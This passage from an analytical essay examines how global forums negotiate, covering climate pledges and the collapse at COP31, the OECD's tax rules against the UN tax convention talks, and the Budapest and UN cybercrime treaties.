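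The pledges fall far short of what the 1.5°C goal requires. According to UNEP estimates reproduced by Desdemona Despair, fully implementing the latest pledges would cut global emissions by 11 to 15 percent between 2025 and 2035. Returning warming to 1.5°C by 2100, after temporarily exceeding it, would require a 45 percent cut. Even if developing countries also fulfilled the pledges they made conditional on aid, emissions in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes too high, compared with total global emissions of 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025. Over the past decade, 63 countries reduced their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

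| Projected warming by 2100 | UNEP | Climate Action Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Current policies | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
| If governments meet their 2030 and 2035 pledges | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |

The UNEP figures come from Borenstein (2026), *UN projections say world is losing ground*, and the others come from Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026). UNEP's estimate of warming under the pledges rose by 0.1°C in a year, partly because the American pledge no longer counts.

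The gap between the two rows is a rough measure of the treaty's depth. If governments kept every near-term pledge, the world would be only 0.1 to 0.2°C cooler than under current policy, so the pledges add little to what governments are already doing. But some governments may have adopted their current policies because of Paris, and if so, the comparison understates the treaty's effect. Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* reported in 2025 that a decade of policy under the agreement had brought projected warming below 3°C for the first time. It is hard to say how much of that is due to the treaty, because solar and wind power also spread faster than the most optimistic forecasts.

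### No overall deal at Antalya

COP31, held in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, tested whether a universal forum could strengthen these pledges. It ran two days late and, for the first time since Copenhagen, ended without an overall political decision, according to the European Parliament Research Service's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026). Russia and a group of oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia blocked any reference to moving away from fossil fuels. The presidency then proposed an "Antalya pact" that left out such a reference, and the European Union, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

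At Antalya, the more ambitious states decided that a weak text was worse than none, although theories of consensus predict that they will settle for what the least willing states will accept. Consensus gives the ambitious states a veto too, but they can use it only to block a decision, not to make the oil exporters accept a stronger one.

Accounts differ over who was isolated, and no vote took place that could have settled it. The European Parliament's researchers count more than 130 parties that refused the text. Writing for Third World Network, a group often critical of rich countries' positions, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*. They say that the African Group, the Arab Group and others, more than 100 developing countries in all, did not support the EU's demand for a fossil fuel roadmap, and that many were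 willing to adopt the pact despite its weak terms on finance. Part of their account relies on unnamed sources. Together the two totals exceed the convention's membership, so some countries must appear in both, probably because their governments took one view and their negotiating group another.

The presidency still counted 36 agenda items on which countries agreed, including the future of a climate adaptation fund, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. Outside the formal talks, around 80 countries signed a pledge to raise electricity's share of energy use to 35 percent by 2035. The failure to agree on a final pact revived calls to reform decision-making by consensus. An item on decision-making was already on the agenda, but the parties could not reach consensus on it and postponed it to the next COP.

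### Falkner on small climate clubs

Frustration with these conferences has led many people to propose that a small group of large emitters negotiate instead. In *A Minilateral Solution for Global Climate Change?* (2016), the political scientist Robert Falkner sorted the arguments for such proposals under bargaining efficiency, club benefits and legitimacy.

The argument from bargaining efficiency is that fewer governments can reach a deal faster, and that about twenty governments account for most emissions. Falkner doubts that the number of governments negotiating was the main obstacle. The large emitters had already met in smaller settings, such as the G20 and the Major Economies Forum, and disagreed there too. He does think small groups can help the major powers talk to each other.

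Copenhagen supports both of his claims. A small group set aside the drafts from two years of open talks and quickly agreed on its own short text, largely by leaving out duties its members would not accept. Tuvalu and Bolivia wanted a stronger agreement, so their absence from the final meeting cannot explain why the text was weak.

Club benefits are advantages that members can keep from outsiders. Everyone benefits from a more stable climate, so a climate club has to offer something else, such as shared technology, linked carbon markets or better trade terms. Nordhaus's tariff on non-members is the best-known version. Falkner thinks such benefits could help a group of ambitious countries do more and discourage free riding among them, but he is much less hopeful that the benefits could bring in all the major powers.

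The EU already charges importers for the carbon emitted in making certain goods. This charge differs from Nordhaus's general tariff, but developing countries still complained at Antalya that it was a unilateral trade measure. A benefit can therefore work economically and still make other negotiations harder.

Some people defend clubs on grounds of legitimacy, even though clubs are usually criticised for excluding states. These supporters argue that great powers have special responsibilities and will take a process more seriously if it gives them a larger role, as the UN Security Council does. Falkner accepts that a larger role might strengthen their commitment, but he also recognises that clubs would disadvantage states that would suffer most from climate change but are excluded. He prefers clubs that support the UN process to clubs that replace it.

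Inviting representatives of the excluded countries can reduce that drawback. Denmark did this and won over the spokespeople for the islands, Africa and the poorest countries. It did not win over Tuvalu, which belonged to the same island group as Grenada but did not consider itself bound by Grenada's consent. Negotiators at Antalya raised the same difficulty seventeen years later. According to Chatterjee and Kung, one of them warned the presidency not to assume that a whole group agreed just because some of its members had met the EU.

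## International tax: from the OECD to a United Nations convention

In international tax, governments are changing the forum, whereas climate negotiators stayed in one universal forum and changed the kind of deal they made there. For about sixty years, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly rich states, has led the work on which country may tax a company that operates in several. It opened that work to other countries in 2016, but this evidently did not settle African governments' complaint about who wrote the rules, and in 2022 they asked the United Nations to take over the work.

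### Which country may tax the profit?

Suppose a company sells $100 million of online advertising a year in a country, the market country, where it has no office or staff. A subsidiary in a low-tax hub owns the software, signs the contracts and books the $30 million profit. The hub taxes profits at 5 percent and collects $1.5 million. The market country's rate is 30 percent, so it would collect $9 million if it could tax the same profit. The parent company's home, a third country, may also want a share.

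Two countries sign a tax treaty to avoid taxing the same income twice. The treaty usually lets the market country, where a foreign company's customers are, tax the company's business profits only if the company has a fixed place of business there. This rule caused less trouble when a company needed a shop or a warehouse to sell abroad. *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) traces the approach to the League of Nations, which produced the first model treaties in 1928. The OECD inherited it and publishes a model treaty that governments copy from. The UN also has a model, which leaves more taxing rights to the country where income arises, but no government has to use it.

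Bajpai cites an estimate by the Tax Justice Network, which campaigns for a UN treaty, that governments lose $480 billion a year to tax abuse, including $311 billion because multinationals shift profits to tax havens. Lower-income countries lose only $47 billion of the total, but that equals 49 percent of their public health budgets, compared with 9 percent for richer countries. Estimates of hidden profits depend heavily on the method.

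### Joining after the agenda was set

In 2013, with G20 backing, the OECD began a project against "base erosion and profit shifting", which is what the company in the example is doing. OECD and G20 governments agreed on a package of measures in 2015. A year later the OECD set up the Inclusive Framework, which other jurisdictions could join on an "equal footing". In return, new members had to commit to the 2015 package, including four minimum standards, and let other members review their compliance. Membership has since passed 145, according to IBFD's *UN Tax Convention Debates Intensify over Mutual Administrative Assistance*.

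Most developing countries had no vote on the 2015 standards and had to accept them to join, so the equal footing applied only to later decisions. China and India did better in the ozone talks by staying out until the terms changed.

African governments have made this their main argument. In August 2026, OECD members asked for the UN treaty to recognise existing arrangements for sharing tax information. Kenya replied that those arrangements were not inclusive, because many UN members were absent when other governments developed the rules, according to IISD's *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* (2026). Zambia, speaking for the African Group of 54 states, made the same point about standards on harmful tax practices, such as special low rates that draw profits away from other countries. The Bahamas also said in 2025 that international tax procedures had neglected countries outside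 the OECD, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–6 February 2025* (2025).

It resembles the objection to signing a treaty that others drafted, except that members of the Inclusive Framework could help write any later rules.

Nobody disputes the order of events, but it is harder to show that it made the rules worse for latecomers. African governments often point to their losses. A panel led by Thabo Mbeki, the former South African president, found in 2015 that Africa was losing tens of billions of dollars a year to illicit financial flows, and Bajpai cites a later UN estimate of $88.6 billion. But illicit flows include smuggling and other crimes, which would continue whoever wrote the tax rules.

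The content of the rules is better evidence. Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2026), a running record of the talks, argues that the OECD forum on harmful tax practices approves many of rich countries' generous tax incentives, although these draw revenue away from poorer countries that cannot afford to match them. This is a campaign group's reading, but it fits what one would expect if the countries offering the incentives also defined which practices were harmful. The UN Secretary-General's 2023 report on tax cooperation also found that developing countries faced serious barriers to setting the agenda at the OECD.

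The OECD replies that most members of the Inclusive Framework come from outside the OECD, that the Framework decides by consensus, and that developing countries have used this to win concessions. Some countries outside the rich world also defend OECD standards. In the August 2026 debate on harmful tax practices, Thailand, Peru and the United Arab Emirates joined many European countries in wanting to link the UN treaty to the OECD's work. Peru asked what gap the new article was supposed to fill.

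But consensus helps latecomers less than the OECD suggests. It lets a member block a new rule but not repeal an old one, because countries that like the old rule can object. Most developing countries joined after the 2015 standards were in place, so consensus protected those standards. In August, India and Honduras proposed a reasonable test, under which the UN could build on existing standards that countries had developed inclusively and should fill the gaps where developing countries had taken no part.

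### The two-pillar deal

In 2021, members of the Inclusive Framework reached a deal covering cases like the one in the example. It had two parts, or "pillars". Pillar One would let market countries share the right to tax a quarter of a company's profit above a 10 percent margin, if its worldwide sales exceeded €20 billion. Pillar Two set a minimum tax of 15 percent for companies with sales above €750 million. If a hub taxed profits at a lower rate, it could collect the difference itself. If it did not, the parent's home country could, and if neither did, other countries where the company had staff or property could.

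Assume that the company in the example is large enough for both pillars and makes the same 30 percent margin everywhere.

| Rule | What the market country may tax | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Usual tax treaty | Nothing, as the company has no office there | $0 |
| Pillar One | $5 million, a quarter of the profit above a 10 percent margin | $1.5 million |
| Pillar Two | Nothing; the extra $3 million goes to the hub or another country | $0 |
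| Tax on all profit where the customers are | $30 million | $9 million |

Developing countries did influence some of the terms. Small economies got a lower sales threshold under Pillar One, and some poorer countries could choose whether to accept binding arbitration of disputes. But Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, four of the Framework's 140 members, refused the deal in October 2021. Nigerian officials said that few companies operating in their country would be large enough for Pillar One to apply. The deal also required members to give up their own taxes on digital services, and Kenya had introduced one that year. Nigeria went on to lead the campaign at the UN.

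The 136 acceptances did not bring Pillar One into force. Its treaty text, published in 2023, requires ratification by at least 30 countries that together are home to at least 60 percent of the parent companies it covers. By the treaty's count, nearly half of those companies are based in the United States, so the other countries cannot reach 60 percent without it. This gave the United States a veto from the start, whereas Russia gained one over Kyoto only after the Americans had refused to ratify. The United States has not ratified the Pillar One treaty, and in January 2025 President Trump declared that the whole deal had no force there.

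Pillar Two did better. The European Union and dozens of other countries began to apply it, mostly from 2024. The United States kept its own minimum tax instead, so other governments could have used Pillar Two to collect more from American companies. Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that did this, but dropped the idea in June 2025 after the other G7 governments agreed to exempt American companies from those Pillar Two charges.

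The Inclusive Framework approved a package with this "side-by-side" exemption in January 2026. According to IBFD, the OECD presented the package as a way to simplify compliance and ensure a level playing field. In the example, the hub may still collect the extra $3 million from an American company. If the hub does not, no other country can collect it under Pillar Two, although the United States may collect something under its own law.

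Tax Justice Network's *The last chance* (2026) estimates that American multinationals shift 24 percent of their global profits away from where they earn them, compared with about 17 percent for multinationals from other countries. If this is right, the exemption covers the companies that shift the largest share of their profits.

The OECD can still claim some output legitimacy. Pillar Two still raises the tax on low-taxed profits of non-American companies, and hubs now have a reason to charge 15 percent themselves, since another country may otherwise collect the tax. The exemption may also have saved the minimum tax, which several governments might have abandoned under American pressure. But the claim is weakest for market countries with few company headquarters, including most of Africa. They had the least say over the original agenda, and Pillar One, the part of the deal that offered them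 something, has never taken effect.

The way governments agreed on the exemption also revived the old complaint, because seven large economies had settled its main terms half a year before more than 145 jurisdictions approved it.

### The votes in the General Assembly

Nigeria submitted the first UN resolution for the African Group in late 2022, well before the exemption. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote, perhaps because it committed governments only to begin discussions. Governments started to divide when the Assembly moved towards a treaty.

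| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Assembly agrees to begin talks (resolution 77/244) | No vote | No vote | No vote |
| December 2023 | Assembly sets up a committee to plan a convention (78/230) | 111 | 46 | 10 |
| August 2024 | The committee approves terms of reference | 110 | 8 | 44 |
| December 2024 | Assembly adopts the terms of reference (79/235) | 119 | 9 | 43 |

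The Assembly figures come from EY's *UN General Assembly approves Terms of Reference for Framework Convention* (2025), and the committee figures come from Tax Journal's *UN tax framework convention terms of reference adopted* (2024). Austaxpolicy's *125 countries vote for creating a UN tax convention* reports a larger majority, 125 to 48, from an earlier vote in the Assembly's economic committee.

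Most of the governments that voted against the plan in 2023 had stopped opposing it as a whole by the end of 2024, but about as many as before still objected to parts of it. In the final vote in December 2024, nine countries voted against the resolution: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members of the European Union now abstained. Before that vote, the Assembly voted separately on two paragraphs of the resolution, and 49 countries opposed one and 48 opposed the other.

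The terms of reference call for a framework convention with general commitments and two early protocols with more detailed rules. One protocol covers cross-border services, including digital ones. The second covers tax disputes, a subject delegates chose later. The convention is meant to address tax avoidance by rich individuals, illicit financial flows, harmful tax practices and the exchange of information between tax authorities. Governments are to finish all three texts in time for the Assembly session that opens in September 2027.

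### An American exit and a fight over voting

The negotiating committee first met in New York in February 2025. On the first day, the American delegate said that the convention's goals were inconsistent with his country's priorities and that the United States would oppose the outcome. His delegation then walked out. It called on others to follow, but none did, according to Eurodad's *An important step forward for UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2025).

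The remaining states spent most of the week on how to make decisions. The European Union, Japan, Canada and others wanted consensus. The African Group wanted to aim for consensus but vote when talks stalled, so that no group of countries could hold up the timetable. Norway and Mexico proposed a two-thirds majority as a fallback. China and India both wanted a rule between consensus and simple majority voting.

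On the last day, France proposed an amendment requiring consensus, and Italy, Malta, Czechia and the United Kingdom supported it. Ghana asked for a vote, and delegations rejected the amendment by 98 to 42, with 10 abstaining.

The rules that delegates then adopted tell the committee to seek consensus first. If it fails, a simple majority can decide on the convention, but substantive decisions about a protocol need two thirds, as EY (2025) and Damiani, in *United Nations makes progress on development of universal cooperation convention*, both explain. (Earth Negotiations Bulletin's introduction gives two thirds for all matters of substance, but the same report has Canada complaining about the simple majority.)

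The two-thirds rule gives the richer countries some protection on the protocols, where most of the money is. The 98 delegations that defeated the French amendment made up 70 percent of those voting for or against. The same countries could pass a protocol, but it would fail if five of them changed sides. The same is true of the 112 countries that outvoted 49 in December 2024. Several countries in this majority have separate interests, including China, which has sided with European countries on some of the most disputed points.

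Five negotiating sessions have followed, in New York and Nairobi. The sixth opened in Nairobi on 30 November 2026 and runs until 10 December, and three more are due in 2027. At the start of the fourth session, Navid Hanif, a UN assistant secretary-general, said that the convention's legitimacy would depend "not only on what we agree but on how we arrive there." This is an argument from input legitimacy, and it was an odd one to make to countries that had just lost a vote on the process. Italy raised the process again in August 2026, when it blamed a dispute over the treaty's objectives on the terms of reference having been adopted without consensus.

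### A right to tax that became weaker

One delegate called the article on taxing rights the heart of the convention. The co-lead, the official who directs work on the text, has written three drafts of the article, and its wording has changed a great deal between them.

The United Nations' *Co-Lead's Draft Framework Convention Template* (2025), from October 2025, gave every jurisdiction where a taxpayer does business, including the place where a company has its market, a right to tax the resulting income. The market country in the example would have had a clear claim. The next version, the United Nations' *Co-Lead's Draft Framework Convention Template* (2026), reduced this to a right to tax "a portion", but it also required countries to renegotiate any existing tax treaty that conflicted with the article. Bloomberg Tax's *Treaty Override Objections Dominate First Hours of UN Tax Talks* (2026)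 reports that many delegations objected to this requirement in February 2026. Some complained that they would have to reopen 3,000 treaties.

By July 2026, the article no longer gave any jurisdiction a right to tax. Tax Justice Network's *Report of the Fifth Session of negotiations* (2026) reproduces the new text, under which a fair allocation "shall reflect the real economic contribution" of each jurisdiction. The relevant factors include markets, revenues, users and data, and a company does not need to be physically present. The article also no longer included a duty to renegotiate, and countries would only "explore and pursue cooperative approaches".

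Germany welcomed the change, though it still found the legal meaning too vague. Zambia, speaking for the African Group, said that without the duty to act, the article contained no commitment.

A milder version of the duty survives in Article 21 of the July draft. According to PwC's *UN tax negotiations move from concepts to treaty text* (2026), the article preserved existing treaty rights but required "progressive and meaningful steps" to bring tax treaties into line with the convention, including renegotiation where necessary. Brazil explained that countries would have to make their best efforts to align their treaties, with no guarantee of success. Many European and other developed countries opposed even this weaker requirement.

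The African Group and its allies could have prevented this weakening without consensus, because the convention needs only a simple majority and they had the votes. They have not used their majority to insist on the stronger text, presumably because a treaty that the richer countries refuse to ratify would be worth much less.

The article also has a problem that has little to do with rich countries defending their revenue. The draft joins the conditions on its list with "and", so India and Peru worried that a country might have to meet every one. The market country in the example has customers and users, but the company could argue that it creates the value elsewhere. South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asks for "or" instead in *SC Inputs on Workstream I* (2026). With "or", the market country, the hub and the home country might all claim the same $30 million, a risk raised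 by China, Singapore, Denmark and Norway. France observed that each country seemed to have its own idea of a fair allocation.

### Taxing sales, and opting out

The services protocol is more specific. The July draft would let a country tax fees for services, payments for automated digital services, and insurance premiums when the payment comes from that country. The tax would generally be on a gross basis, as a percentage of the payment with no deduction for costs. PwC adds that developing countries want the protocol to mention AI services explicitly.

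A gross tax would raise more money for the market country in the example. At a hypothetical rate of 5 percent, it would collect $5 million on sales of $100 million, more than three times what Pillar One offers. Tax authorities also would not need to know the company's costs, which the African Group argues makes the tax practical for those with few staff and little information. But if the company's profit were only $3 million a year, it would still owe $5 million and make a $2 million loss. Many OECD countries oppose gross taxation for this reason. Negotiators are discussing caps on the rates and an option to tax net profit, but in August neither Switzerland nor Kenya thought the draft of that option would work.

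The co-lead reminded delegates in August that the committee would vote on the protocol if it could not reach consensus. According to IISD, some European delegates responded by asking for "optionality", which would let a country choose which of its tax treaties each provision changed. China also wants flexibility, while the African Group and India oppose letting countries opt out of the central rules. Agata reports in *Rich countries push to preserve the status quo in UN tax convention* that Tanzania warned that optional protocols, opt-outs within them and reservations to the convention could together leave only a collection of voluntary choices.

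So outvoting the richer countries may not get the majority what it wants. As a vote becomes more likely, those countries have more reason to demand opt-outs, and a protocol full of opt-outs could pass with wide support but change few tax bills.

The disputes protocol raises the same question about existing treaties. Many OECD countries, with China and the United Arab Emirates, want current procedures to continue unless both parties to a treaty agree to replace them. The African Group wants the UN procedures to apply unless both parties agree otherwise, because it thinks many treaties reflect an old imbalance in bargaining power. The two sides also disagree about binding arbitration, which the African Group rejects even as an option, on grounds of sovereignty.

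Africa Confidential's *African negotiators claim ground in global tax battle* (2026) judged the August session an important procedural gain for African governments but not a substantive breakthrough. The Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi* reports that the revised convention, which the co-lead issued on 16 November, meets some states' demands but leaves several of the most important questions open. The revised text also drops the definition of illicit financial flows, which had covered tax avoidance as well as evasion. Many European countries had argued that avoidance is legal and does not belong in the definition.

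### Will the home states join?

Opponents of majority voting predict that the UN will produce a tax treaty that the countries where multinationals are based will not join. Singapore said in February 2025 that tax rules decided by a simple majority would not be widely adopted, and Canada has made a similar argument. The prediction already holds for the United States, home to most of the large technology companies.

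It has not come true for anyone else so far. Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and the members of the European Union are still negotiating, even though the first three voted against the terms of reference. Alex Cobham, the head of the Tax Justice Network, takes this as a sign that they want to be part of the new system. He may be right, but a government can also stay in order to weaken a text it will never ratify, and it gives up very little by staying. Germany told the August session that the draft's mix of broad principles and imprecise obligations was unacceptable.

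The Tax Justice Network argues that most of these governments are working against their own interests. With Public Services International, a federation of trade unions, it estimates that taxing multinationals where their real activity takes place would raise another $500 billion a year. Agata reports that France would gain $25.5 billion, Kenya would collect more than five times as much corporate tax as it does now, and Nigeria would collect more than seven times as much from multinationals. The International Chamber of Commerce published modelling in which a UN proposal hurts developing countries, but José Antonio Ocampo, a former Colombian finance minister, called that analysis flawed.

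The $500 billion figure depends on all governments dividing profits by the same method, and they are far from agreeing on one. A finance ministry might reasonably doubt that it would receive the money, and it may care more about keeping its own companies' taxes predictable.

### Could a treaty work without them?

The opposite prediction is that a UN treaty can succeed even if the home states stay out. Suppose the company in the example is American. The treaty cannot bind the United States, which has not joined, but the American parent sells in the market country only through its subsidiary in the hub. If the market country and the hub both accept the services protocol, the protocol can change the tax treaty between them, and the market country can tax the subsidiary's sales without US consent.

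If the hub stays out, the old treaty continues to block the tax, so the hub's participation is essential, perhaps more so than the home country's. Ireland, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Singapore all host subsidiaries of this kind. All four are at the talks and have favoured consensus or something close to it.

In other cases the market country can tax without a UN agreement. Kenya and Nigeria have no income tax treaty with the United States, so no treaty stops them from taxing an American company that sells directly to their residents. A UN protocol could still help them by setting a common rate and method, and by making other countries less likely to tax the same income again.

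Other parts of the project depend much more on the home states. To tax net profit, a tax authority needs accounts that the company may keep abroad, and to tax a rich resident's offshore wealth, it needs information from the country where the wealth is held. Settling a dispute over double taxation takes at least two governments. The gross tax on services is the part that many OECD countries most dislike, but it needs the least cooperation and so is the most likely to survive if the United States stays out.

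The larger threat to a treaty without the United States is economic. Canada scrapped its digital services tax in June 2025, days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. In the same month, the United States won its companies' exemption from parts of the OECD minimum tax by threatening a retaliatory tax. Kenya or Ghana would find it harder than Canada to resist such pressure. A treaty might give them some protection, since sixty countries are harder to punish than one, but each would still have to negotiate with Washington separately over trade and aid.

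PwC, which advises many of the companies concerned, expects that US absence could limit the convention's effectiveness, especially if the final text departs far from current rules, but thinks the UN's work could still influence national laws and future tax treaties. That influence is probably the most supporters can count on if the United States and the main hubs both stay out. If the hubs join, the treaty could do considerably more, and their governments still have three sessions in 2027 to say what they would accept.

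## Cybercrime: one treaty from the Council of Europe, another from the United Nations

The UN tax convention is still under negotiation, but the UN has already finished a cybercrime treaty in response to the Budapest Convention of 2001. Russia, India and some developing countries had long complained about the Budapest Convention, which a mostly European group wrote. Both treaties deal with the same problem, so comparing them shows how a like-minded coalition and a universal forum each approached it.

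Much of the problem in investigating cybercrime is getting evidence. A thief in one country can empty a bank account in another through a server in a third, and the police need the server's records before someone deletes them. Usually, one government formally requests the records from another. India reportedly waited an average of three years and four months for a response, according to Kovacs in *India and the Budapest Convention*.

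### A European treaty that others could join

The Council of Europe, a body of European states separate from the European Union, negotiated the Budapest Convention between 1997 and 2001 with Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States. The treaty took effect in July 2004. Each party must criminalize certain acts, such as breaking into computer systems. It must give its police power to order companies to preserve and hand over data, to search computers and to intercept messages. It must also help other parties obtain electronic evidence and keep a contact point open around the clock for urgent requests.

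A state outside the Council of Europe can accede to the Budapest Convention only by invitation. *From Budapest to Hanoi* (Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, 2025) explains that reviewers first examine the state's criminal law and human rights protections. Every party must then agree to invite it, and the Council's Committee of Ministers must approve by a two-thirds majority.

Membership has still grown steadily. Kovacs counted 48 parties in March 2016, and the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 in June 2026, with 13 more states invited to join. Of the 14 most recent to join, seven are African and four are Pacific island states. According to the Council of Europe's *Benefits of acceding*, more than 164 countries have used the treaty as a guide or model for their own laws, so it has influenced many that have not joined.

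### The objection to a treaty others drafted

India is one of the countries that changed their laws but did not join the treaty. According to EU Cyber Direct, a project on European cyber diplomacy, India largely aligned its laws with the treaty in 2008, but its government regarded the treaty as discriminatory because India had taken no part in drafting it.

Kovacs doubts that this was the whole reason, because in 2012 India ratified a convention on tax assistance that the OECD and the Council of Europe had written without it. Kovacs concludes that the complaint about drafting was shorthand for complaints about content. The cybercrime treaty's list of crimes leaves out terrorism, which was among the Indian government's most pressing concerns. India also had reason to want firmer promises of help, since a party can refuse requests that it thinks would harm its "essential interests".

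The most disputed clause is Article 32(b). It lets police in one country obtain data stored in another without asking the other country's government, if someone with lawful authority over the data consents. Kovacs imagines a hostile state claiming that someone used a computer in India to commit a crime on the hostile state's territory, and that the computer's owner has agreed to a search. The hostile state would not have to tell the Indian police.

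Russia objected to the same clause, but it could not claim to have been excluded. Alexander Seger, who used to run the secretariat of the treaty's committee, points out in Just Security that Russia belonged to the Council of Europe at the time and helped prepare the treaty. G8 ministers had also agreed to the provision in Moscow in 1999. Seger believes Russia really stayed out because it had little interest in cooperating against cybercrime and because most parties rejected its vision of state control over information. He has an interest in defending the treaty, so his account of Russia's motives is weaker evidence than his account of who took part. South Africa also helped negotiate the treaty and signed it, but never ratified it because of concerns about sovereignty.

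Brazil had called the treaty biased towards the West and complained of having had no part in the drafting, EU Cyber Direct reports, but it began the process of joining in December 2019 and acceded in November 2022. Platonow (2022), in *Brazil joins Budapest convention against cybercrime*, gives the official reasons. Brazilian authorities would get evidence from abroad faster, and the parties included the countries involved in most of Brazil's current cases of legal cooperation. Brazil evidently decided that these practical benefits outweighed its complaint, since nobody had reopened the text for it.

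So whether a government had helped draft a treaty did not determine whether it joined. The objection to being left out still matters, because an absent government cannot put its own problems on the agenda, as African governments complained about the OECD Inclusive Framework. But a role in the drafting will not satisfy a government that mainly dislikes the content.

### From a divided vote to a signing in Hanoi

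Russia lobbied for a UN treaty in 2010 without success and circulated a draft in 2017. In December 2019, the General Assembly voted 79 to 60 to begin negotiations. The Lowy Institute notes that more countries opposed the resolution or abstained than supported it. India voted in favour and Brazil abstained. The United States and European governments voted against it because they wanted other countries to join the Budapest Convention instead.

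Not every country that supported the Russian proposal shared Russia's aims. According to an article in Lawfare, such proposals appeal to developing countries that see the gains of the internet economy going elsewhere while they bear the costs of cybercrime and have few means to fight it.

The UN talks opened in early 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and produced a text in August 2024. That was faster than the negotiation of the Budapest Convention, though delegates could copy from that treaty. Most of the delay had come earlier, when governments could not agree whether to negotiate.

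In the final session, Iran, with Russia's support, forced seven votes trying to remove human rights safeguards. Only about twenty countries sided with it each time. If the committee had needed consensus on every article, Iran alone could have blocked the safeguards, so majority voting made the text stronger. The General Assembly then adopted the treaty by consensus on 24 December 2024.

In October 2025, 72 states signed the UN convention in Hanoi, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*. They included Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, but also Britain, France and Brazil. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime expected the treaty to soon reach the 40 ratifications it needs to enter into force. In early December 2026, Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counted 96 signatories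 but only three ratifications, by Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. The United States has not signed.

India hesitated again, although it had spent five years helping to negotiate the text. It did not sign in Hanoi, which The Mainstream (2026) attributes to the rejection of its proposals to keep institutional control over citizens' data. India signed on 25 September 2026. In his announcement, quoted in Business Standard's *Jaishankar signs UN cybercrime convention, meets Russia's Lavrov at UNGA* (2026), the foreign minister praised the treaty's value for international cooperation but did not explain the delay. India's behaviour fits Kovacs's reading that it cared more about content than participation.

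Participation seems to matter more in Indonesia, which signed a day earlier. In *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty*, Agusman and Rosandry (2026) cite Indonesia's role in writing the treaty as a reason to ratify it. The same argument would not work for the Budapest Convention, which Indonesia did not help write.

### How the texts differ

Most of the UN text comes from the Budapest Convention or from earlier UN treaties on organised crime and corruption. Council of Europe analysts, quoted by Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, call the police powers in the two cybercrime treaties "more or less identical".

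| | Budapest Convention | UN convention |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | Hacking, illegal interception, computer forgery and fraud, child sexual abuse material, copyright infringement | The same except copyright infringement, plus grooming children, sharing intimate images without consent, and money laundering |
| Sharing of electronic evidence | For any crime | For the treaty's own crimes and any crime punishable by at least four years in prison |
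| Human rights | Domestic law must protect rights adequately, with reference to named human rights treaties | Parties must respect their existing human rights obligations, without naming a treaty, and may not use the text to justify suppressing free expression |
| Who may join | Members of the Council of Europe, the four other states that helped negotiate it, and others that all parties accept | Any UN member |

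The UN treaty provides for sharing evidence on fewer crimes than the Budapest Convention does, because it excludes minor ones. It also lacks the newer tools in a protocol to the Budapest Convention, such as faster ways to identify an account's owner, though only four states had joined that protocol by June 2026. But it covers freezing and confiscating criminals' assets, which the Budapest Convention does not. The cooperation articles that Propp and Kennedy-Mayo describe include nothing like Article 32(b), the clause India and Russia had disliked most, and a separate article protects sovereignty.

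The treaties are harder to rank on safeguards. The UN treaty has more of them, including rules on personal data and a right to refuse help if a request seeks to punish someone for their race, religion or political opinions. But the Budapest Convention requires each party's domestic law to provide "adequate protection of human rights and liberties", while the UN treaty largely relies on each state's existing obligations, which vary. China, for example, has not joined the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, which the Budapest Convention names.

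Under the theory of consensus, a forum that included Iran and North Korea should have produced a much weaker text. Seger credits a coalition of democracies, mostly aligned with the Budapest Convention, which insisted on a narrow treaty consistent with that convention. They could insist presumably because they already had a working treaty to fall back on if the talks failed. The UN talks even helped the Budapest Convention, which more than ten countries joined during the negotiations. A coalition that acts first can therefore strengthen its position in a later universal negotiation, at least when it has a finished text that others want to use.

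### Is the UN treaty easier to abuse?

Rights groups and technology companies opposed the UN treaty together, which is unusual. One rights group called the treaty's articles on cooperation a "blank check for surveillance abuses". The UN's own human rights office said the treaty lists possible safeguards but lets each state decide when and how to apply them. Microsoft objected to a power to question anyone who knows how a computer system works. It feared that a government could force Microsoft engineers to reveal secrets when they travel. Security researchers, who break into systems to find flaws before criminals do, wanted an exemption from the hacking offences. The final text includes approving language about their legitimate work but no exemption.

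The UN treaty also defines some crimes more loosely than the Budapest Convention does. Computer fraud requires a loss of property under the Budapest Convention, but under the UN treaty it can cover a deception that merely leads someone to do something they would not otherwise have done.

Many governments reply that the treaty protects rights better than earlier UN crime treaties and about as well as the Budapest Convention. The Council of Europe broadly agrees, even though the UN treaty rivals its own. It calls the UN text "a narrow criminal justice treaty" with the minimum safeguards that cooperation needs. Supporters also argue that developing countries need the treaty. Rich countries have many bilateral agreements on extradition and evidence, but many developing countries have few, and the UN treaty can serve as the legal basis for a request where no agreement exists.

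The two sides differ over cases like this one. Suppose a government makes insulting its president punishable by five years in prison and wants the emails of a critic who has fled abroad. The sentence is long enough for the crime to count as serious under the UN treaty, so the government can ask the country that holds the emails for help. That country may refuse on the grounds that the request is political, but to do so it has to recognise that the request is political and be willing to offend the government that sent it.

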